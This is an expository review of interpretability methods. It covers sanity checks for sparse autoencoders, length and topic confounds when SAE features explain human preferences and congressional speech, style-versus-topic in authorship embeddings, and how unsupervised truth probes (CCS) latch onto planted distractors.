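A measure of computation may separate trained networks from random ones better than a measure of text does. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares several authors with the study by Heap and colleagues, uses one SAE on the input of a network component and another on its output, then calculates the Jacobian, a table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. More of the entries were close to zero in trained networks than in random ones, meaning that each output feature depended on fewer input features. This held for ordinary SAEs as well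 as for the new kind, which is trained to make the Jacobian sparse. The two kinds of SAE had very similar label scores, so the scores did not reflect the difference in sparsity.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

A random network tests whether the features depend on what the model learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and instead randomised parts of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones, which limit what training can change in the decoder (the feature directions) or the encoder (which determines when features fire):

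- In the **frozen decoder**, the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the vectors that detect each feature stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers built the soft-frozen version because they suspected that SAEs might achieve most of their performance by making small adjustments to random directions. During ordinary training, they had seen one SAE explain 80% of the variance in the activations after 5% of the training steps, when most of its directions had barely moved. By the end of training it explained 86%.

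They report that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability is measured as accuracy on a detection test of 200 features, each with 50 passages that activate it and 50 random ones that do not. The sparse probing test uses only the best feature for each concept. In causal editing, they swap feature activations to make the model answer as if Paris were in Japan, while trying not to change other facts, such as the language Parisians speak.

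These figures come from more than one restricted SAE. The following results are averages over three training runs of one common type of SAE in the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

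The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored the 0.73 for causal editing but did worse than the frozen decoder at sparse probing. Choosing the best of three baselines for each measure makes the restricted SAEs look stronger than any one of them is.

Causal editing scores also need a baseline. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others, so it would score about 0.5. In the two other layers that the researchers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The restricted SAEs scored 0.48 to 0.52, but matching the fully trained SAEs means little here because those barely beat an edit that does nothing.

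Across all the layers and SAE types with repeated runs, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

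A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to random, but it leaves plenty of room for learning. If $d_0$ is a direction's random starting value, training can turn it into

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $d_0$. If $u$ points towards a true feature of the model, $d$ will have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore be about thirty times better aligned with a true feature than a random one.

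Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given true direction lying within the 0.8 limit of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out near-perfect alignment, but a direction can be useful without it. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered sparse probing only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This suggests much of the performance does not depend on moving the decoder. It may depend on the encoder, which is free to learn in both versions.

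A label describes when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder can still learn which texts activate each feature, so its label score is not a score for random features. The soft-frozen SAE's average score of 0.88 mostly shows that labels can be accurate without well-aligned decoder directions.

The frozen encoder is a much stricter test, and its labels did far worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, where chance is 0.5. It is the closest counterpart to the random directions in BERT, whose top examples seemed as coherent to annotators as those of real neurons. The detection test also includes weaker activations and requires the label to predict unseen passages, which may be why random directions did much worse here. Still, 30% is high enough that a researcher who publishes a handful of well-labelled features needs to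 report how many others there were.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

Because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, combining about 20 of them on average in each activation vector. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, then measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest direction in the SAE's dictionary.

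When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For one type, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any SAE direction. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9% of the true features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

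Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. At the chosen frequencies, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for roughly 50 to 60% of all activations. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features, which may include the ones that matter most in a safety audit. A reader also can't tell from the unexplained variance whether the SAE found the right directions or a different set that reconstructs the same vectors.

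The test may exaggerate the problem. Its artificial data had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in the SAEs trained on Gemma, so the true features overlapped more. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. The researchers repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. TopK did not keep this advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions remained competitive with the fully trained one.

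Later work on real models also found that better reconstruction can make features less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Raising the number of active features per token from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error, but it also reduced the rate at which rare features stayed active, from 65% to 50%. Many rare features only just made it into the active set, so a small change in wording was enough to push them out.

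Other evidence is more favourable to SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that if a model's representations are sparse combinations of fixed features, SAEs with a suitable sparsity setting should recover the most common features first, and more of them as the dictionary grows. In their tests on two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15%, and usually none, for a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance.

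This agrees with the artificial data on which features an SAE finds first, but it suggests that a small SAE that recovers only common features may be doing as well as its size allows. The features are also unlikely to be arbitrary products of random starting values, since those would rarely match between SAEs. However, the matches don't show that the model learned the features. An ampersand feature could appear in SAEs of every size and on many collections of text, even if the network were random. Repeating the comparison on randomised versions of the two embedding models would show how many of the stable features depend on training.

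## Preference and political-text features after controlling for length and topic

When researchers use an SAE to find what distinguishes some texts from others, it matters less whether a network had to learn a feature. Length and topic are still a problem, because a feature's label can lead researchers to attribute an effect to a text's content when it comes from length or topic.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to study preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. To produce this data, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People tend to pick longer responses, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, identified length as a major factor behind the improvements reported for RLHF. Any feature that correlates with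 length can therefore look like something people want.

### Features in the difference between two responses

Movva and colleagues turned each response in a pair into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one embedding from the other. They trained an SAE with 32 features on these differences, and about four features were active on a typical pair. Unlike the SAEs described so far, this one allows negative activations. A feature's activation is positive when response A has more of some quality, negative when response B has more, and zero when the two don't differ. The researchers trained a separate SAE on each of seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

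GPT-5 labelled each feature by reading five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's activations and describing what set the two responses apart. It did this five times with different samples. A smaller model then read each label alongside 300 held-out pairs on which the feature was active, and judged whether the label applied more to response A (+1), response B (−1) or neither (0). The label's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's activations. The researchers kept the label with the highest fidelity and dropped the feature if that correlation was not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

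This threshold is low because, with 32 features and 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and at that level the label explains only about 3% of the feature's variance. The average fidelity was 0.33, or about 11% of the variance. The figures are also slightly too high, because the same judgements were used to choose the best label and to test it. On average, 19.6 of the 32 SAE features passed, but so did 12.7 of 32 individual embedding dimensions, which were not trained to be interpretable.

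The fidelity test also can't rule out that a feature simply follows length. Such a feature could pass the test under the label "gives specific details", just as one passed under "careful explanation" in the invented chatbot data. The test leaves out pairs on which the feature is zero, so it can't show how often the feature misses its concept.

The last step brings in the human choice. For each feature, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

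$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activation and $\ell$ is A's word count minus B's, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Raising $z$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{\beta}$ if $\ell$ is held constant. The researchers also report a more readable figure, the difference in predicted win rate between pairs where the feature is positive and pairs where it is negative, again with $\ell$ held constant. On LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbot responses, Markdown formatting such as headings and lists raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. The paper's full lists contain 160 features from the seven datasets, slightly more than its average pass rate implies, and 98 of them predicted the choice after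 controlling for length.

Three outside machine-learning researchers then rated 47 of the strongest predictive features from five datasets, an exercise Movva and colleagues describe as a basic "sniff test". They judged whether each concept was interpretable, meaning clear enough to recognise in a response, and whether it was helpful for understanding what people prefer. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. The raters were not asked whether the label matched the feature, so a clearly worded spurious label would do well on both questions.

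### Two questions about length

A feature might itself measure length, or it might measure something else and predict people's choices only because people tend to choose longer responses. The feature's leakage, the $R^2$ from regressing $z$ on $\ell$, tests the first possibility without using the human choices. The regression above tests the second, because $\beta$ shows whether the feature still predicts the choice when length is in the model.

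A significant $\beta$ is evidence about people's choices and only indirectly about whether a feature's label is correct. Suppose length explains 90% of a feature's variance and the remaining 10% reflects a friendly tone that readers like. Then $\beta$ will be positive, and a label such as "gives thorough explanations" will wrongly seem correct even after controlling for length. Suppose instead that a feature correctly detects worked examples, but readers prefer responses with examples only because they are longer. Then $\beta$ will be zero even though the label is right.

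Movva and colleagues state in one sentence that "length-like" features emerge as preferences without the control. The appendix they cite for this compares embedding models and random seeds. They neither list nor count the features that appear without the control, so readers cannot tell from the paper how many labels the control removed.

The paper's lists do show that features with length-like labels can have large effects after the control:

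| Dataset | Label, shortened | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Short, minimal response | −34 |
| PKU | Brief reply without explanation | −28 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| Reddit | Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| Reddit | Detailed multi-sentence response with explanations | −10 |
| HH-RLHF | Verbose, detailed response | +2 |
| HH-RLHF | Terse answer with no elaboration | −1 |

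One possible reason is that the regression measures length as a difference in word count. Responses of 120 and 20 words differ by as much as responses of 500 and 400 words, but readers probably notice the first difference more. If their choices depend on the ratio of the lengths, $\ell$ misses part of the effect, and a feature that tracks the ratio will still predict the choice even if it measures only length. Adding the logarithm of the ratio to the regression would test this. Another possibility is that the Tulu and PKU features respond to missing substance rather than to a low word count.

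Two of the Reddit features have labels about long or detailed explanations, but their effects have opposite signs. Each effect comes from a separate regression that controls only for length, so the opposite signs can't result from adjusting one feature for the other. At least one label must leave out something that mattered to Reddit's voters.

The paper's measure of overall accuracy does not control for length. A regression on all 32 features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model fine-tuned on the same task. (AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.) The paper does not report an AUC for word count alone, so some of the features' predictive power could come from length.

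### Length as a route to the reader's approval

Useful detail makes responses longer. If readers like detail, then length is a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

A linear version shows how much it removes. Let $u$ be the appeal of a response, $z$ its amount of detail and $\ell$ its length:

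$$u = cz + b\ell, \qquad \ell = az + \text{other causes of length}.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives detail a total effect of $c + ab$, but a regression that includes $\ell$ estimates only $c$. Suppose a worked example adds 80 words, every ten extra words raise the chance of winning by half a percentage point, and the example raises it by another 2 points regardless of length. The total effect is 6 points, but the regression estimates only the 2 points that don't come from length.

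Whether the other 4 points should be attributed to the example depends on why longer responses win. If readers value the content of the extra words, the control has removed a real effect of the example. If they simply prefer longer responses, 80 words of padding would have produced the same 4 points, and the example's content would not explain them. The regression gives the same result in both cases. Padding is worth taking seriously because *Loose lips sink ships*, by Shen, Zheng and colleagues, found that reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, often favour longer outputs that don't contain correspondingly more helpful information.

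Readers may also use length as a clue to quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot responses, and compared only responses to the same prompt. Features such as length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities participants had said they cared about, such as factuality and creativity. Chen and colleagues draw on a theory of judgment in which readers can't observe a quality like informativeness directly, so they infer it from visible cues. If length is such a cue, padding can make a response seem more informative without adding information.

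In another check, Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare the features with the reasons people had written for choosing a response in one dataset. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features, so the features do relate to qualities that people notice. But this check may not reveal the influence of length, because a reader swayed by length might well write that a response had "helpful and practical tips". Chen and colleagues found that people's stated reasons followed perceived qualities more closely than measured features of the text.

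People also differ in how they respond to length. In PRISM, those who asked for longer answers gave length more weight in their ratings than those who asked for shorter ones. A regression with one $\gamma$ for everybody fits neither group well, and the estimated effect of a feature that is more common in one group's conversations could reflect this difference.

Holding length constant also changes the meaning of the coefficient. A response with more detail and the same number of words must have less of something else, such as caveats, pleasantries or repetition, so the regression compares detail with whatever it replaces.

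Specially written responses can separate these explanations better. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs designed to isolate content quality from verbosity, and train reward models on them. A similar test of a label would rewrite one response in two ways, once with padding that adds no information and once with more detail at the same length. If padding raises the feature's activation, the feature responds to length. If readers prefer the padded version, they favor length itself. Adding detail without adding words will usually change the style too, so these pairs need checking for new nuisance variables.

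The uncontrolled effect is the right one for predicting what a reward model will learn from the data because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature from people's choices even if the feature didn't cause them. Someone studying why people prefer certain responses also needs the effect after controlling for length.

### When a preference depends on the topic

Controlling for length doesn't help when the nuisance variable is the topic of the prompt. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points of win rate. The examples suggest that they lost because they strayed from the prompt. People had asked for ideas for an elegant outfit or help with building a website, and one of the responses had turned to the environment. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators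 described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. The label describes those responses correctly, but the result isn't evidence of how people would react if they had asked about sustainability. The SAE was given only the responses, so none of its features could represent whether a subject suited the prompt.

Movva and colleagues checked for a similar problem on LMArena, where responses that avoided sexual content lost 14 points. Many of those responses might have been refusals, which people also disliked. The effect persisted when they added the refusal feature to the regression. It also didn't change when they removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused (8.8% of the data). The second check is stronger because it doesn't depend on how accurately the feature measures refusals.

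This problem is common in research on political speech. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on the US Congress. Language about national parks helps predict a speaker's party, but national parks aren't inherently a partisan issue. Public land is unevenly distributed across the states, so members may mention parks because of the state they represent.

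Suppose, for example, that 1,000 speeches come from states with large parks, 700 by party A and 300 by party B, and another 1,000 come from other states, 300 by A and 700 by B. Both parties mention parks in 20% of speeches in the first group of states and 2% in the second. Party A then mentions parks in 146 of its 1,000 speeches and party B in 74, although both mention parks at the same rate within each group.

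### Group means, weights and interactions

Xu and colleagues start from a standard method for finding differences between two sets of documents. They train an SAE on the documents' embeddings and use a lasso to choose the features that best predict which set a document belongs to. A lasso is a regression that penalizes the total size of its coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. A language model then labels the chosen features. In the example above, an ordinary lasso would select a national-parks feature.

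Their first change is to subtract group means. If document $i$ belongs to group $g$, they replace its feature activation and its outcome by

$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \bar z_g, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y_g,$$

and fit the lasso to these values. Only variation within groups remains, so the difference between the parties in the invented example disappears. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted each conversation's average from the features of its responses.

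Subtraction doesn't stop a large group from dominating the result, so Xu and colleagues also weight each document in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which gives every group the same total weight. This makes the result less precise. With groups of 100 and 900 documents, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 360 documents.

Both steps assume that a feature's effect has the same direction in every group. If a feature points to party A before an election and to party B afterwards, the two effects can cancel, and subtracting the means of each period doesn't bring them back. Interaction terms can, because they give each group its own slope, like the separate slopes for each corpus in the BERT example. For a feature $z$ and a group indicator $C$ that is 0 or 1, the model becomes

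$$\eta = \beta z + \delta C + \theta\,(z \times C).$$

If $\beta = -1$ and $\theta = 2$, the slopes in the two groups, $\beta$ and $\beta + \theta$, are −1 and +1, which average to zero when the groups are the same size. Xu and colleagues select a feature if either coefficient is large.

The methods were tested on summaries of congressional bills, arranged into pairs of corpora with known differences. In one test, both corpora contained bills on the same six topics, three from social policy and three from government and the economy. Within each topic, the two corpora covered different subtopics, for example mental health in corpus A and the drug industry in corpus B. The methods had to recover the three social-policy differences. In the hardest setting, social policy made up only 20% of corpus A.

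In a second test, five subtopics appeared in corpus A before 2011 and in corpus B afterwards, while five others did the opposite. In both tests, a language model applied each generated label to unseen bills, and the researchers compared its answers with the correct ones. They report F1, which combines the share of selected bills that were correct with the share of correct bills that were selected, and is 1 for a perfect label.

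| Method | F1, social policy rarest in A | F1, reversed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Label written from randomly grouped bills | 0.228 | 0.381 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.230 | 0.362 |
| Subtract group means | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Subtract group means and reweight | 0.534 | 0.335 |
| Interaction terms | 0.211 | 0.576 |
| Label written from examples of the true difference | 0.684 | 0.788 |

Ordinary lasso did no better than random grouping in either test. Subtracting means and reweighting raised its F1 from 0.230 to 0.534 in the first test, and each step contributed. Interaction terms were the only method that clearly helped in the second test, but they didn't help in the first. They add a new variable for every combination of feature and group, and these variables are mostly zero because SAE features are sparse.

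The first result measures how well a method can be steered as much as how well it avoids false leads. Xu and colleagues gave the new methods the three topics that mattered, but ordinary lasso had no such information. Lasso could have used its three selections on real differences in economic policy and still scored badly. Social policy was rare only in corpus A. It made up 80% of corpus B and half of all the bills in every setting, so ordinary lasso could separate the corpora fairly well by broad topic alone. Subtracting each topic's mean removes that shortcut. Reweighting raised the three social topics' share of the total weight from half to three quarters, because the method treated all the other bills as one group.

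A researcher has to decide in advance whether effects might reverse. Xu and colleagues assume that reversals are rare in practice, citing a handbook on reviews of medical trials. Human preferences may be less consistent. When Movva and colleagues measured the same qualities in several datasets, flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. Estimating the effect in each group first would show which model is appropriate.

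### Expert ratings of the features found within groups

Nobody knows the true differences in real speeches, so Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate the labels. They divided speeches from the 2005 to 2007 Congress into those with substantive policy discussion and those that were purely procedural. They also used transcripts of mathematics lessons, where the outcome was how well teachers dealt with students' errors and the groups reflected how well the teachers managed behaviour. Ordinary lasso and the reweighted method each produced ten labels per dataset. Two experts per dataset rated the labels for helpfulness from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

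Most labels had a close match in the other method's list, so the comparison depends on the few that did not. Each method had five such labels, two about Congress and three about lessons. Those from the reweighted method had an average rating of 3.10, compared with 2.50 for ordinary lasso. Two raters scored each label, so the difference is 6 points in total over ten ratings per method, with 2 of those points coming from the four Congress ratings. The direction is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to support a general claim.

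The ratings also measure helpfulness rather than accuracy about the parties. The reweighted method's two unmatched labels for Congress, which concerned border security and good economic news, differed in frequency between the parties by only 1.6 and 0.7 percentage points. Three labels about procedure, such as requests for unanimous consent, remained on both methods' lists. Subtracting group means removes the overall difference between procedural and policy speeches, but Republicans controlled both chambers at the time and may still have made more of the routine requests within the procedural group. Xu and colleagues did not group speeches by state, so the national-parks example remains untested.

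Finer groups would remove more of the effect of topic, but comparisons within a group need texts from both sides, and strict matching can leave few of them. In one simulation with newsgroup posts, Zhong and colleagues matched texts that had similar values on every SAE feature and discarded any set of matches without texts from both sides. This kept only 0.29% of the texts in the group under study. Matching on a small selection of features kept about 15%.

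### When topic belongs to the concept

Zhong and colleagues also assume that the text existed before the treatment whose effect they want to estimate. Party membership doesn't meet that condition, because it comes before a speech and influences what the speaker talks about. Like length, topic can then be a mediator. A party that constantly talks about the national debt has made a political choice, and comparing only speeches about debt would hide that choice. State geography is a better candidate for removal, because members don't choose where the parks are.

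It can be hard to decide whether a feature is a nuisance. One of ordinary lasso's unmatched labels from Congress described criticism of unfair procedure or a lack of accountability, and it was 16.8 percentage points more common among Democrats. Xu and colleagues treat it as procedural talk that their method usefully left out. However, Democrats were then in the minority, and complaints about how the majority runs Congress may be part of what distinguishes an opposition party. This difference may be one of the main findings in a study of partisan conflict, even though it is a nuisance in a study of policy positions.

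The same issue arises when length is part of a feature's label. A feature labeled "terse" should be related to length, so high leakage supports the label. Controlling for word count then tests whether people prefer terse writing among responses of equal length, which is a stranger question than whether they like short answers.

Researchers train authorship embeddings to place two texts by the same person close together, hoping the embeddings will represent writing style. But each person also tends to return to the same subjects. Topic is therefore legitimate evidence for identifying an author but a nuisance variable for measuring style.

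Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained such embeddings on Reddit comments. Each training example had two comments by one author and a third by somebody else. The researchers took the third comment at random, from the same subreddit (a forum on one subject) or from the same conversation. They then measured how well each embedding separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs, again using AUC:

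| Source of the other author's comment in training | Tested on random comments | Tested on the same subreddit | Tested on the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The embedding trained on random comments did best on random comments, but topic could explain much of that success. In the random test data, 55% of same-author pairs came from the same subreddit, compared with 2% of different-author pairs. A rule that checked only whether two comments shared a subreddit would therefore have an AUC of $0.5 + (0.55 - 0.02)/2$, or about 0.77.

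However, the fall to 0.58 may exaggerate the embedding's weakness. In the conversation test, every different-author pair shared a conversation, but only 27% of same-author pairs did. Similar topics were therefore evidence of different authors, which would lower the score of an embedding that relied on both style and topic. An embedding trained on the same data could also learn to treat a shared topic as a sign of different authors. A fully matched design would make shared conversations equally common in both kinds of pair.

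Wegmann and colleagues therefore added a test of whether an embedding places sentences closer together for shared style than for shared content. Each item has an anchor sentence and two candidates. One has the anchor's style but different content, and the other has the same content in a different style. If the anchor is "I regret that I am unable to attend", the candidates might be "The committee has concluded its review" and "sorry, can't make it". The score is the share of items in which the embedding places the anchor closer to the candidate with the same style.

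An embedding that favored neither style nor content would score 0.500. A score of 0.240 means that the content match was closer in 76% of the items, and a score of 0.420 means that it was closer in 58%. Scores this far below 0.500 would be hard to reconcile with a claim that an embedding measures style alone, but they don't show that it lacks information about style. Suppose the squared distance between two sentences is $w_s$ if only their style differs and $w_c$ if only their content differs. The style match is closer only when $w_c < w_s$, so an embedding can represent style well and still fail every item if it gives content slightly more weight.

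The same comparison works for a single SAE feature with a label such as "formal writing". A researcher can measure how much the feature's activation changes when the content changes but the style stays the same, and how much it changes when a paraphrase alters the style. The result depends on what counts as style. Wegmann and colleagues found that their embeddings were sensitive to whether a writer used straight or curly apostrophes, which has nothing to do with content but may reflect the writer's phone or software. This sensitivity would help to recognise an author, but it would be misleading in a feature labelled "formal writing".

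## A search for truth that found planted distractors

The Reddit comments already contained the apostrophes, so Wegmann and colleagues had to discover that their embeddings responded to them. Researchers can also add a nuisance variable to the texts, so that they know its value for every text. If they assign it at random, it is independent of the labeled concept. The best-known test of this kind examined directions that were supposed to represent truth.

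A language model can output a false statement even when its activations contain the correct answer, for instance because it imitates a common mistake. A probe for truth could expose such cases, but training one normally requires correct answers, which people can't supply for questions too hard for them. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

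### The loss for one pair of statements

For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS needs two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers record the model's activation vector at the last token of each. The two vectors differ because the final words differ and because only one of the texts is true. To remove the effect of the final word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. A linear probe then gives each text a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. With $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, the loss is

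$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when at least one of them is 0.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85, so it classifies cats as mammals. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would be perfectly consistent but useless, and the confidence term would raise its loss to 0.25.

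Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test data. This one decision uses the correct answers, and it means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall. Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features in a language model were likely to be as consistent as truth, so these results seemed to support the claim that CCS had found truth.

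### Any yes-or-no property can meet the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any property $h$ that is either 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. If the probe gives $h$ to the "Yes" text and $1 - h$ to the "No" text, the two numbers add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe then answers "Yes" whenever $h$ is 1 and "No" whenever it is 0. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, an even number, so this probe confidently answers "No".

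Real probes don't reach a loss of zero, so a second proof starts from an imperfect one. It replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever the probe's answer differs from the one an arbitrary property would give. In the example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is still 0.01, but the confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because the original formula rewards values near 0 and not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this imbalance by using the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which makes the confidence term 0.01 both before and after the change. The loss then stays the same, while the probe's answer goes from 0.85 to 0.15.

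Both proofs assume that the probe can assign any number to any text. A CCS probe is far more limited because it uses only one direction and its output never quite reaches 0 or 1. It could track the number of letters only if the language model's activations encoded that number in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't show that training would find such a probe. The proofs do imply that a low loss is no evidence for labeling the probe's output "truth". A later paper, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), still interprets the output of a CCS probe as "the model's internal estimate of the truth".

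A nuisance variable also needs a particular form to satisfy the loss. Suppose half of the texts about film reviews end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". A direction for "Banana" alone would fail, because both texts in a pair contain the same added word and would get the same score. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a direction for a combination of features can succeed. For example, a direction could score +1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The two texts in each pair then get opposite scores, which satisfies both terms of the loss, but the answer depends only on the added word. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this direction, because its averages are already zero.

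### Random words, a character's opinion and prompt wording

Farquhar and colleagues tested three language models: T5-11B, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the much larger Chinchilla-70B. They compared CCS with two simpler unsupervised methods that use the difference between the two vectors in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. They trained each method with 50 random seeds.

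In the first experiment, the models read film reviews, and the correct answer was the review's sentiment. The researchers added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods did well without these words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means instead predicted the added word with high accuracy, and many of the CCS probes predicted it perfectly.

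Because the researchers assigned the words at random, word and sentiment matched in about half of the reviews. A probe that predicts the word perfectly must score about 50% on sentiment. A probe that follows neither can also score 50% on sentiment, so identifying which variable the direction follows requires both accuracies.

The methods didn't always find the distractor instead of the correct answer. On film reviews, T5-11B gave a similar pattern with lower accuracies. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, although some of its CCS probes still classified reviews by the added word. In a topic classification task with Chinchilla, PCA and k-means predicted the correct answer well despite the added words.

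The second experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert and said, at random, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. An expert's opinion would normally be evidence about the right answer, so this distractor is less clearly irrelevant than a random word. But a probe trained with labels could still find the sentiment, so the information was available.

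The label "Alice's opinion" could itself be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matches the one in Alice's sentence. Checking for this match is simpler and gives the same answers as tracking Alice's opinion, so the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

In a less explicit version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies, as Alice would have. PCA and k-means mostly stayed correct.

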